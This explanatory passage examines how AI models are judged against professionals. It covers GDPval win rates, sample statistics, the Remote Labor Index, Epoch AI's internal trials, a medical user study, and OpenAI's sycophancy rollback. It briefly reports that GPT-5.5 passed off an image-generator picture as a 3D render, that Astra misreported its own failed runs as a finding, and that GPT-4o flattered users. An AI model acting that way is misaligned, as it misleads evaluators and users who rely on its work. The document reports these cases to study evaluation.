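Even specialists' labels can leave it unclear whether a win rate includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues give GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0% and define a win as work that graders rated better than the professional's. Towards AI gives almost the same figure, 38.8%, as wins plus ties. Both labels can be right only if there were hardly any ties. If 39% counts wins alone, part of the apparent jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 comes from a change in the counting method.

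### Why 1,980 verdicts count as about 582

Each model in GDPval received nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. If these were independent, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 1.1 percentage points. But all nine verdicts on a task involve the same request and the same professional's work. If that work was poor, the model will probably win most of the nine, so the last few verdicts add little information.

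Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample, the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative:

effective sample = total verdicts ÷ (1 + (verdicts per task − 1) × within-task correlation)

The correlation is 0 if verdicts on the same task are no more alike than verdicts on different tasks, and 1 if they are always identical. If the correlation is 0.3, an illustrative value and not a measurement from GDPval, the effective sample is 1,980 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.3), or about 582. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 582), or about 2.1 points.

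| Assumed correlation | Effective sample | Standard error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 1.5 points |
| 0.3 | 582 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 396 | 2.5 points |

Correlation between verdicts can change a conclusion. Claude's 47.6% is 2.4 points below 50%. That gap is just large enough to be statistically significant if the verdicts are independent, but chance could easily explain it if their correlation is 0.3.

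Hiring more graders for the same tasks barely improves precision. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of verdicts on 220 tasks would be equivalent to only about 733 independent ones (220 ÷ 0.3). Spreading the same 1,980 verdicts over 660 tasks, three for each, would give the equivalent of about 1,238, but would require writing 440 more tasks. Analysts who have the individual verdicts can avoid assuming a correlation by averaging the nine verdicts on each task and calculating the standard error from the spread of the 220 averages.

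### Better on average, dangerous in the worst case

Suppose pharmacists answer 1,000 questions about quellarin and every answer earns 4 out of 5. A model earns 5 on 990 of them and 1 on the other ten, where it doubles the dose. The model's average is 4.96, higher than the pharmacists' 4, but only the model gave answers that could poison a patient.

The Kenyan averages have the same limitation. The best model averaged 4.68 for severity of harm. That could mean that 68% of its answers got a 5 and the rest a harmless 4, or that 92% got a 5 and 8% got the worst possible score. To tell these apart, a hospital needs the full distribution of scores, and preferably the text of every low-scoring answer.

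In GDPval, experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic. Since the model lost at most 61% of its comparisons, that is just under 2% of all its work, not counting any dangerous work that won. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work this way, so the figure can't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than a person. Small samples also can't rule out rare catastrophic answers. A model that gave none on 220 independent tasks could still give them up to 1.4% of the time, at 95% confidence.

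Someone therefore has to check the work, which uses up much of the time that a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and checking an answer took 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, but if a professional has to redo the 61% of tasks where its answer falls short, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-5.2 Thinking's success rate of 70.9% and the other figures unchanged, the saving would be about 43%. Neither calculation includes the harm from a serious mistake that the checker misses.

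### From graded tasks to accepted projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether models can finish paid freelance work. It has 240 real projects from 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the model's files with those a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept the model's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's.

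On paper, that is close to GDPval's count of wins plus ties, yet the results are far apart.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D design, architecture, video, audio, web apps |
| Professional's average time | About 7 hours | At least 25 hours |
| GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the professional | 70.9% | 2.5% |

The two tests may have run GPT-5.2 with different settings and tools, but that probably doesn't explain most of a gap this wide. The kind of work probably matters more than the length of the task. Models in GDPval won less often on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index was no lower on tasks that took professionals longer. A model can write some code in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't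 transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could transcribe quickly.

Newer models have improved fast. The same update, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's figure represents about 38 projects, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21%. Some of the rise is due to better tools, including a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

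A verdict can depend heavily on what the evaluator opens. In one floor plan project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have been rendered from the project's 3D model, which was crude and misshapen, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. An automated judge, tuned on earlier models, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted.

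Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with a majority of three deciding each project. Evaluators who reject nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, so the figure is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems. Agreement may fall as models improve and more projects become borderline.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect models that do better on the tests to be more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that models could automate whole professions.

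In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get, and it made one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count every task as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

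A partial score can mislead, as one of Astra's mistakes shows. Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. It may well have earned points for running the experiment and writing it up, but a reader who trusted the conclusion would have been worse off than with no report.

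The next round, in November, included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall index of model capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. This is strong evidence that a high GDPval score doesn't mean a model is ready to replace staff, but it comes from one organisation with demanding standards. The result also depends on which tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove every task that models master, the rest will always make models look unready.

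### When the user is a member of the public

A professional can spot some of a model's mistakes, but a patient may not know which symptoms to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through scenarios with one of three models or with whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

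| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations show that this was partly because users often left out important details and didn't always pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among other suggestions. An expert who graded the models' answers to complete descriptions would have seen neither problem.

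The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, so the size of the gap could be out of date. The method is still valid because the only way to measure the gap is to test people and models together. For quellarin, that would mean giving volunteers a patient's history and checking what dose they decide to take, including when the history mentions kidney disease and the volunteer doesn't think to tell the model.

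### How developers act on expert verdicts

Developers use expert verdicts alongside other evidence to decide whether to release a model, and the two can conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o. Automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers, who specialised in model behaviour, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company called the release the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch, even when quantitative results are good.

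The testers' warning was right but vague, which may have made it easy to overrule. If they had marked the problem passages and rated the severity of each, the decision-makers would have had specific evidence to weigh against the trial, and might also have seen how often the problem occurred.

Developers also use expert verdicts to train models. For a later update to ChatGPT, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians, who wrote ideal answers to sensitive messages and rated the safety of existing answers. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians then reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

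That is a large improvement by the clinicians' standards, but people from the same network helped set those standards and judge the result. If they all overlooked a kind of harm, the training wouldn't have addressed it and the review wouldn't have revealed it. A developer can reduce this risk by asking clinicians who took no part in the training to judge new conversations. It can also follow up with users, since even a good answer may not lead a distressed person to get help.
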